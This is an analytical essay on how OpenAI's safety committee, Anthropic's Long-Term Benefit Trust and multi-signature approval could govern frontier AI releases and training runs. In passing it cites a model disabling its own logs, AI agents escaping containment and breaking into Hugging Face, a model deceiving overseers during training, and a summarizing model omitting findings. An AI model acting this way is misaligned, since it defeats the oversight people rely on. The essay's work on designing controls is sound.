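The foundation has 11 directors. Nine of them also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, which assesses the first year of the agreements. These nine must weigh shareholders' interests against the public's on most business questions but disregard shareholders' interests on safety, sometimes in the same week and about the same product. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

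Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The *Report Card* says that D'Angelo, one of the committee's first members, personally owns part of the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. That stake would give him a financial interest in OpenAI's growth even if he owned no OpenAI shares. None of these ties shows that anyone voted badly.

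The foundation also has a financial interest in the company. It received a 26% stake at the restructuring, worth about $130 billion then and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It also holds a warrant for more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed. Because the foundation is a stockholder, the mission-only rule, read literally, forbids directors to consider the value of the foundation's shares when they decide about safety. They may find that difficult, because those shares will also pay for the foundation's charitable work.

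OpenAI's agreements contain partial remedies. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and most of the company's directors must be independent of management, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. Critics tend to overlook that the overlap also has a benefit, since directors who sit on the company's board know its plans and finances and are harder to mislead. A completely separate board would have fewer conflicts of interest but would depend more on what management chose to send it.

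The committee is more evenly split than the full board between members who serve on both boards and members who serve only on the foundation's. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still on it, three of its five members serve on both.

### Part-time members and borrowed staff

The committee's members all have other jobs or commitments. They can ask good questions, but they need help to check the answers. If management reports that a model switched off its logs because of a software bug, someone has to read the logs and perhaps run the test again. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The foundation had not appointed a chief executive either.

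Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, did little to correct this impression when he testified in the Musk case. Asked about safety research, which the foundation has no obligation to conduct, he called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That was still an odd way to describe a foundation whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

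The foundation could get staff if it wanted them. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the people and resources that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. Management can't lawfully starve the committee of help. If the committee has no analysts of its own, the foundation's directors have either not asked for any or not thought them necessary. (They may also have some and not have told anyone.)

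OpenAI has given at most a partial account of how the committee would stay informed. It said in 2024 that the committee would hear regularly from the company's safety and security teams and would receive technical assessments of current and future models and reports on models already in use. The arrangement is reasonable, but all the information comes from employees of the company that wants to release the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said that the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the containment failures that led up to the break-in.

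Nathan Calvin, of the policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. He said the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper. Ten months later he signed the critical review. He is not neutral, since Encode campaigns on AI policy and OpenAI had subpoenaed him during the Musk lawsuit, but he had said in advance what would change his mind.

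### What counts as safety and security

OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Not For Private Gain assumes that the contract exists and remains in force, but says OpenAI has revealed nothing about it. OpenAI also hasn't explained how it interprets "safety and security", even though the mission-only rule and the approval right apply only to safety and security matters.

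Kolter takes a broad view, telling O'Brien that the committee deals with "the entire swath" of such issues, from weapons of mass destruction to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. But the chair's view does not bind the company's lawyers. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. One could reasonably classify a military contract as a safety decision, an ordinary sale or a political question, and whoever classifies it also decides whether the committee has a say.

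The same uncertainty affects most of a developer's decisions. The committee can certainly stop a release. It also oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it could be argued that its approval right covers starting a training run, continuing one after a warning, or using a model inside the company. But the memorandum lists halting a release as the most drastic measure and never mentions halting a training run.

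OpenAI could clear this up in the report it must publish at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain has asked it to use the first report to explain the committee's scope, staff and interventions. The restructuring's first anniversary passed in late October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December. The memorandum doesn't require the report to discuss the committee, so it may not help much even when it comes out.

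### Christiano joins the committee

On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as its second foundation-only director. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on the committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's judgements. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing frontier models. He remains a government adviser, and in that job he will recuse himself from model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

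In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. The foundation cites his record of challenging the industry as a reason for choosing him, and says its governance is stronger with people who question prevailing assumptions.

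The *Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum, made during an uproar over safety. The timing does look convenient, but OpenAI could have met the deadline by appointing a banker, and it chose someone who can read a safety evaluation and knows how researchers might fool themselves. That partly answers the complaint about staff, although one expert with other duties can't replace a team. The agreements don't specify how the committee votes either. If it decides by majority, the two foundation-only directors would need at least one other member's vote to halt anything.

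Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does poorly by that standard, since its two formal requests became public only because Musk sued. A halt to releases also might not address Christiano's greatest worry. He expects that AI able to automate AI research could lead to superintelligence within months, and this could happen inside the company while the committee waited for a model to review.

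### After a stock market listing

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the foundation's control, which rests on a special class of shares, Class N. These shares give the foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds them, and only the foundation's board can decide to give them up. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or weaken the rights attached to those shares. Before agreeing to such a change, the foundation must give California 21 days' notice, which gives the state enough time to go to court but no veto.

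Investors' one direct way to push back would be to remove directors of the company. This takes a two-thirds vote of shareholders, who can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carried one vote and the foundation still held 26%, removing a director the foundation supported would take about nine in ten of the remaining votes. If new share sales reduced the foundation's stake to 20%, it would take five in six. Shareholders could not remove anyone from the foundation's board or the committee, including Kolter and Christiano, but committee members who sit on both boards could lose their seats at the company.

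The approval right is harder to assess because it depends on the unpublished contract. The right might continue unchanged after a listing, or a clause in the contract might end or narrow it. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the right would survive. The listing might reveal the contract's terms, since American securities rules generally require a company going public to file its material contracts, and a contract that lets a committee block the company's main products would seem to qualify. A listed company may also have to explain to investors why a major launch is late, so the committee's next formal request for a delay might become public within days, along with its effect on the share price.

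## An independent trust elects the directors

OpenAI's committee judges releases one at a time. Anthropic instead relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares in the company but elect most of its directors, who can replace the chief executive. Anthropic had to file its charter and the trust agreement before it listed its shares on November 19, 2026, so outsiders can now examine this arrangement more closely than OpenAI's.

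### The case for choosing directors

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that directors normally answer only to shareholders and are often paid in shares, which pushes them towards shareholders' financial interests. It added that most of the people a dangerous model could harm never deal with the company and have no such power over its directors. Public benefit status allows directors to weigh these people's interests but doesn't make directors answer to them. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which has votes but no financial stake.

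Electing directors has some practical advantages over ruling on each model. Trustees need to judge people, which outsiders can do part-time, without having to understand test results or be available at all hours. A board's authority also covers everything the company does, so management can't avoid it by calling a military contract an ordinary sale, as it might with OpenAI's committee. The directors could intervene in any of the four decisions, including starting a training run and using a model internally. A chief executive who knows that neither he nor the investors chose most of the board may also become more careful long before any vote.

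The obvious weakness is the trustees' distance from the work. A trustee worried about a model has to persuade the directors, who then have to persuade or overrule the chief executive. Anthropic accepted this in 2023, expecting the board to make the important decisions and the trust to deal with long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had an incentive to test for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to market.

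### Trustees, directors and founders

The idea dates from 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early funding round. Lawyers then looked for weaknesses in the design, and the committee became a trust. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Under the rules announced at the time, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so they can remove a colleague by not re-electing her.

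Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. According to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), the other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. One seat was still vacant in late October.

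The trustees' power comes from a single share. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
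| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

The founders' 50.1% lets them elect three of the seven directors and settle most other shareholder questions, but the trust chooses the other four. Two of the founders, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, sit on the board.

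The trust's majority may be less secure than the table suggests. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the charter sets additional approval requirements for one of the four seats the trust fills. If the trust needs someone else's consent to fill that seat, it can fill only three of the seven by itself.

The founders' share has no economic value, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing control. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company, while the trust's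 share has no expiry date.

After the founders' share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. The staggered terms will slow any new shareholder who wants to change the board, and could also slow the trust unless the trustees are willing to remove directors before their terms end.

### Changing the trust or ending it

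The trustees can't veto every change to the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees.

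Anthropic called the last route a failsafe, because designers rarely get such a structure right on the first try. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. A June article in Fortune (2026) about a paper on the structure called the provision a "kill switch". The paper nonetheless concluded that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's.

For a long time the trust agreement was secret, and outsiders could only guess at its details. On October 7, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported finding nothing in the charter then in force that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so any way to bypass the trustees had to be in that agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic filed the agreement less than three weeks later.

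The critic Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' special shares presumably exist partly for such votes. Stokel-Walker describes changing the structure as very difficult because it requires substantial agreement from several parties.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is better protected from outside investors than from the company's own people. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases would have little chance of abolishing it. To abolish it, the founders would have to win over their staff, whose jobs and shares depend on the company. Many of the staff joined because they care about safety, and they might side with the trustees in a dispute over a dangerous model. But OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, so a trustee would be unwise to count on the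 staff's support.

### Who can enforce the trust

Suppose management ignored the trust's right to fill a board seat, or the trustees simply stopped doing their job. According to Sharma, the trustees, the company and the founders' joint company can each enforce the trust agreement. An outside investor, or a group of them, must meet a much harder test:

- They must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes, a total that leaves out the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own.
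- They must have held that much continuously for at least a year.
- They must keep it until the lawsuit ends.

At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing, 10% of all the shares would cost $150 billion. The real price would be lower because non-voting shares don't count towards the total, but it would still be tens of billions of dollars. Someone who bought on the first day of trading couldn't qualify until November 2027. They would also have to keep the shares through a public fight over who controls the company, when they might most want to sell.

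There is a good reason for a high threshold. Without one, impatient investors could sue the trustees again and again until they chose more compliant directors. But the same rule shuts out a pension fund that thinks the trustees are too lax. (It restricts only lawsuits over the trust agreement, and Sharma points out that shareholders keep their other legal remedies.)

Nobody on Sharma's list represents the public. California can sue OpenAI to enforce its promises about its safety committee, even if everyone at OpenAI is content to let them lapse. But if Anthropic's trustees, founders and managers all agreed to let the trust become inactive, it is hard to see who would have both a right under the agreement to object and a reason to do so.

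### A vote on the argument from rivals

The trust has one direct power over safety decisions. It and the board must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from rivals' models. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on the report themselves.

For example, a developer might admit in a report that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but argue that two rivals already sell models that are just as helpful. The argument may be correct, but every developer can make it at the same time. If three companies each decide that the other two have made caution pointless, all three will release their models without showing that they are safe. It makes sense to require approval from people who don't profit from the release, particularly because the decision depends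 partly on the state of the industry and not just on the model.

The rule has also become more important. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals did, so its executives now have more reason to point to those rivals. Because the report needs the trust's approval, the trustees can block it just by not agreeing.

The power applies only if somebody decides that a report relies "heavily" on the comparison. Company staff draft the report, and they could base it on the model's safeguards and mention rivals only as a supporting point. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how the board, the trust and management would settle a disagreement. The trustees would be in a stronger position if they, rather than management, decided which reports needed their approval.

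The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This might be more useful than the vote because it gives the trustees information from reviewers whom management didn't choose.

Beyond that, the trust mostly has a right to be notified. Before the listing, the charter required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. loops assumes this was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

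Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. For releases, the policy supports that description only when the case for releasing a model rests mainly on the argument from rivals.

In the earlier example, a model switched off its own logs nine days before a March 1 launch. If management argues in its report that better monitoring has solved the problem, the trustees have no vote. They can call the directors they elected, who could order six more weeks of tests. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them, though probably not by March 1. If management argues instead that a rival's model is just as likely to hide its actions, the trustees can hold up the report's approval by themselves. If a training run went wrong overnight, it would be over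 or out of control before the trust could act.

### Empty seats and familiar faces

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston records that the company announced this majority on April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The majority ended in May, when Jay Kreps, another director the trust had elected, resigned. By October 7 the trust still hadn't replaced him.

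That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but if the board had split evenly over a risky release, Amodei could have broken the tie. For at least four months, then, the trust had the power to choose a majority of the board but had not done so, and the trustees could have fixed that by appointing another director.

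Trustees own no shares, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a financial interest in pleasing its executives. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left a vacancy on the trust in August when he became the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that such an interest affected anything he did. Requiring former trustees to wait two years before joining the company would remove the doubt, with few drawbacks.

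The founders also helped to select the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Concern about their independence has weakened as the original trustees have left, since the trustees now elect their own successors, but people often choose successors who resemble them. Management is also involved in selecting directors. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its usual rules because the trust controls the board, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee.

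Mowshowitz's more basic complaint is that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The first trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. None of the four trustees serving in October had made a career in AI safety research. One could reply that trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models, and that Bernanke has at least run an institution through a crisis.

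That reply would be stronger if the directors had the missing expertise. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills, as they should, but neither is an AI researcher. OpenAI's committee has two members who could spot a badly designed safety test themselves. Anthropic's directors and trustees depend more on what the company's staff tell them, at least until they ask for an outside review.

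The trustees can disagree publicly in the commentary that ends Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. If they used the commentary to describe a decision they had opposed, management would have to answer them in front of investors and the press.

The trust has no veto, but Anthropic could reasonably argue that four good directors are worth more than a part-time panel with one. That may be true for a question as large as whether to build superintelligence at all. It is less convincing for smaller decisions, because removing directors, the trust's main power, is so drastic that it would be hard to use in an ordinary dispute. A trustee who thinks one launch should wait six weeks is unlikely to dismiss the directors over it, and the directors know this.

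### Ninety days without a launch

Even if directors want to delay a model, the company has to be able to pay for the delay. Sharma suggests that before a launch, the board should ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day postponement, including which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe its customers, and what would happen to its cash, its forecasts and its employees' pay. Sharma presents the 90-day figure as a stress test, and no rule requires a wait of that length.

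Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what a delay would cost it. According to Mowshowitz, the company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 45% more than in the second, and $131 billion on hand in October, before the listing brought in more. If a delay stopped that growth for a quarter but customers kept paying for existing models, Anthropic would lose roughly $7.6 billion in sales. Even if it lost a full quarter's sales of $16.8 billion, the loss would be about an eighth of its cash.

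Future spending is a bigger worry. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. The effect of a delay depends on when the bills fall due. If Anthropic paid the $800 billion evenly, it would owe about $20 billion a quarter over ten years, or about $40 billion a quarter over five. Both figures are more than it now earns, so the company has committed itself to growing quickly. Its cash could still cover one quarter's payment at either rate with no revenue.

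Some of Anthropic's financing makes a delay easier and some makes it harder. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips, has provided $42 billion in notes at 9% interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic had drawn the full amount, a 90-day delay would add about $0.9 billion in interest. But the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash, so it would not cause an immediate cash shortage.

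Google is potentially more of a problem, because it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, Anthropic could lose several times as much in funding as in sales. Google also competes with Anthropic. Its Class N shares give it almost no say in how Anthropic is run, but it could still make caution expensive through the funding terms.

On these figures, Anthropic could afford one 90-day delay. Several in a row would be much harder to afford, especially if lenders began to doubt that revenue would catch up with the commitments. The six-week delay to pretraining that began in November is not conclusive evidence either way, because most of its effect on sales will come when the next models arrive late.

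Anthropic's directors already have the power to ask for a proper version of this calculation before the next launch. They could also refuse to sign contracts that would make a delay unaffordable. The directors the trust elects would have enough votes to insist on both, provided the trust has filled all four of its seats.

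## Several people must consent, as with nuclear weapons

It is not clear that either OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust has to agree before a training run begins. Yet starting the most dangerous runs may be the decision that most needs a second person's consent. An old model for this is the American rules for nuclear weapons, under which no member of a missile crew can launch a missile alone.

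The case for requiring a second person's consent applies even to a well-meaning chief executive, because anyone can be exhausted, threatened, bribed or wrong. A company can correct most mistakes about a product after launch, but it may not be able to correct a training run that produces a system it can't control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a powerful enough model could escape or manipulate its overseers before its training had finished. If only one person had to approve the run, the model would need to deceive only that person. Requiring several signatures would also make it harder for one ambitious person to build a superintelligent system alone, which matters because whoever controls the first such system might be able to do things that nobody could undo.

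In Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a project run by the US government, a board of technical experts would vote before pretraining, before the later stages of training, before internal use, and whenever the model was to get access to new systems or more computing power. Each vote would need a supermajority. A private developer could copy most of this, but the proposal relies on an act of Congress to make the board's votes binding, so a company would have to bind itself through its charter or a contract.

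### Two keys and one order

The two-person rule requires two authorized people to act together before a dangerous operation can proceed. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the aim as ensuring that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The department's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* requires both people to have technical knowledge of the task and to be in a position to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized. A 1996 Department of Defense manual, since replaced, set much the same standard for the armed forces.

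Launching a Minuteman III nuclear missile from underground ordinarily takes at least four people, working in crews of two. At a demonstration in California described by Stars and Stripes (2025), the crew first checked that the order was authentic, confirming each step aloud, and then both members turned their keys at the same moment. In an older control room described in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the keys were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. Each crew casts only one "launch vote", and the missile needs votes from two separate crews, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*.

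None of the four decides whether to use the weapon. Only the president may give that order, and nobody else has to agree. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never otherwise. The first requirement has shaped the system as much as the second. Wiese explains that other crews can override a crew that tries to block an authorized launch, and that an aircraft could launch the missiles if every crew on the ground were compromised. The program that screens staff looks both for people who might launch without an order and for people who might refuse to turn their keys when they receive one.

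The nuclear comparison supports joint consent less than it seems to. A developer that copied the nuclear arrangement faithfully would let the chief executive order a training run alone, while ensuring that no engineer, intruder or AI agent could start one without that order. Preventing unauthorized runs is worthwhile, especially now that AI agents do much of a developer's engineering. But the arrangement would not protect against a chief executive who is mistaken, and it would select key-holders for their willingness to comply.

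The United States has never required a second person to approve a president's order to use nuclear weapons, so people who want several approvers for superintelligence are asking for more than the nuclear rule provides. They may still be right. The usual reason for leaving the nuclear decision to one person is that incoming missiles might allow only minutes to respond. No training run has to start within minutes, so a developer has time to get several people's consent, which a president might not.

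### How much another signature buys

Under a k-of-n rule, work goes ahead when any k of n named people approve it. Requiring two crew members to both use their keys is a 2-of-2 rule. A bank that needs any two of its three managers to open a vault uses a 2-of-3 rule. A supermajority is also a k-of-n rule. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't fix the size of the board, but one model for it, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, has up to five members. With all five seats filled, a two-thirds supermajority would be four members.

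Requiring more people to consent makes an unsafe run less likely to be approved, but a safe run more likely to be blocked. Suppose each approver wrongly passes an unsafe run 20% of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 10% of the time. (Both figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.) If the approvers' errors are independent, two approvers would both pass an unsafe run 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and three would all pass it 0.8% of the time. A safe run would be blocked 19% of the time with two approvers (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) and 27% of the time with three.

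It is optimistic to assume that the approvers err independently. Suppose instead that half of each person's error comes from a shared cause, such as a misleading test report that they all read. With probability 0.1, they all err because of the report. Otherwise, each errs independently with probability 1/9, so each person's total probability of error is still 0.2. Two approvers then pass an unsafe run with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 0.11, and three do so with probability about 0.10.

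| Rule | Unsafe run passes, if errors are independent | Unsafe run passes, if half of each error is shared | Safe run blocked, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 10% | 27% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 10% | 8% |

On these numbers, a 4-of-5 rule stops unsafe runs about as well as a 3-of-3 rule and blocks less than a third as many safe ones, because a single overcautious member can't stop the work. This is a good argument for a larger panel if the developer can find five people competent to judge.

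But when the approvers share a source of error, adding more approvers can't get the risk below 10%. Reducing the shared error would help more. If the shared cause accounted for a tenth of each person's error instead of half, two approvers would pass an unsafe run about 5% of the time, a lower rate than five could achieve while relying on the same report.

A developer should therefore care more about how its approvers differ than about how many it has. The three vetoes in OpenAI's proposed training guidelines amount to a 3-of-3 rule, but their holders all work for the same company and probably read the same test results. The same is true of Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. An extra approver would be more useful if they worked for a different employer, got information from testers whom management didn't choose, and lost nothing if the training run were delayed by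 two months.

An employee of a rival developer would have a different employer and very different incentives, but would be a terrible choice because the rival gains from every delay. The approver needs to be indifferent to the company's profits.

Approvers who rely on the same AI model could also make the same mistake. If five approvers from five institutions each ask the same model to summarize a 400-page safety case, they may all miss whatever the model left out, by accident or otherwise. At least one of them ought to read the raw test results.

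### A cluster that refuses unsigned jobs

A frontier developer runs many training jobs, most of them small experiments, so requiring signatures for each one would be impractical. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the board to approve training only for large models at a new threshold of computing power. The best measure is probably "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Some developers' safety policies have called for new tests whenever effective compute grew by a factor of two, four or six, and a developer could require signatures at one of those multiples. It should also require signatures to restart a run that somebody stopped for safety reasons. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority for that decision, though even a junior engineer could order the initial stop.

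The signatures don't have to be a formality that the company can skip when it is busy. A computing cluster could check them before it starts work:

1. The team that wants the run writes a job file listing the code, the data, the starting model, the maximum computing power and an expiry date.
2. Each approver examines the safety case and signs the file with a private cryptographic key, stored on a small device that only the approver holds. A signature matches one exact file, so any later change makes it invalid.
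3. The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, counts the valid signatures. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a job with three gets no more chips than an ordinary experiment.
4. When the run reaches its maximum or its expiry date, the scheduler stops it, and the team has to ask again.

All of this uses ordinary technology. Nuclear weapons have a rough equivalent, permissive action links, which U.S. Air Force doctrine describes as mechanisms that prevent arming or firing a weapon until someone enters an authorized code.

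The weak point is the handful of administrators who maintain the scheduler and could switch the check off. A Department of Defense directive bars people with "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about how someone might set off a nuclear weapon without authority, from two-person teams that could get access to such a weapon. A developer could likewise keep the scheduler's administrators off the approval panel, and require four signatures for any change to the checking software or the list of approvers. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company that owns them could run the check. A chief executive who wanted to get around the check would then need that company's help.

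Absences are easy to deal with. If four of five approvers must consent, one can be absent, and each can name a deputy in advance. An approver's silence should count as a refusal, because otherwise a training run could start just because someone couldn't be reached.

Dismissal is harder to handle, because a chief executive might remove an objector and appoint a friendlier successor. The safeguards that protect a safety officer's job would help an approver too, but the voting rule can also discourage such dismissals. Suppose the company cancels a dismissed approver's key, still requires four signatures, and doesn't let the successor vote on any run already under review. All four remaining approvers would then have to agree, so dismissing someone would make approval less likely. On the figures above, the four would block a safe run 34% of the time. If the rule instead required a majority of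 whoever was in office, each dismissal of an objector would make approval easier.

### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft and OpenAI have already had a joint body for approving frontier models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies set up the processes of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required one. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a further product. Their staff documented the risks and the tests, which sometimes included tests by outsiders. The board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. It reviewed releases and had no stated role in approving training.

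The best-known dispute about the board concerns a test in India. In a 2024 New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing there in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to prevent a wider launch.

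Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, replied that the tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. A year earlier, the company had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". That statement does not establish what Microsoft was testing by 2022.

Later reporting supports Kokotajlo's account. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the summary, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Madhyamam Online adds that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 in India. If this second-hand report is correct, Shaw's denial was wrong.

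*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the India test.

In 2026, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in court that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, as reported in Futurism's *Under Oath*. According to AI Directory, she checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, found that his account didn't match Altman's, and made sure that the board reviewed the model anyway. Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without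 a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. If Murati was describing the same model, which seems likely, her testimony supports Molo's claim that Altman made a false statement but contradicts his claim that the model wasn't reviewed.

The board's approvers had different employers, unlike the people who hold OpenAI's three vetoes. But Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and wanted to put OpenAI's models into Bing. The two companies could disagree about timing or each other's competence, and OpenAI apparently did object to the India test. They had much less reason to disagree about whether to release a profitable model at all.

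The board also depended on people asking for its approval and reporting the answer honestly. If Microsoft did test GPT-4 without clearance, it could do so because the model was on its own servers and nothing checked for the board's consent. Murati had to consult a lawyer to learn whether her company's rule applied. If each approval had been a signature on a file, Toner could have counted the approved enhancements herself.

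Microsoft no longer presents the joint board as an example to follow in its own decisions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which governs the models Microsoft develops itself, doesn't mention the board and gives executive officers or their delegates the final decision on deployment.

### Delay, careless signing and split runs

The usual objection to joint approval, that it causes delay, is fairly weak for starting a training run that lasts months. Delay is a more serious concern in emergencies. *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) lets people break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens the safety of staff or the security of a weapon, and it specifies that war plan exercises don't count. A developer could write a similar exception for work such as retraining a model to close a security hole that attackers are already using. The exception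 would need to specify that a rival's launch is not an emergency.

False alarms do harm beyond the delay. If three approvers block about a quarter of all safe runs, researchers will see the panel as an obstacle and look for ways around it. They can revise and resubmit a blocked proposal, but a team can also resubmit an unsafe one. Two independent approvers pass an unsafe proposal only 4% of the time, but if the team submits it five times without changes and the panel judges it afresh each time, the chance that it passes at least once is 18%. The panel should refuse to reconsider a run unless the team brings new evidence or a changed plan.

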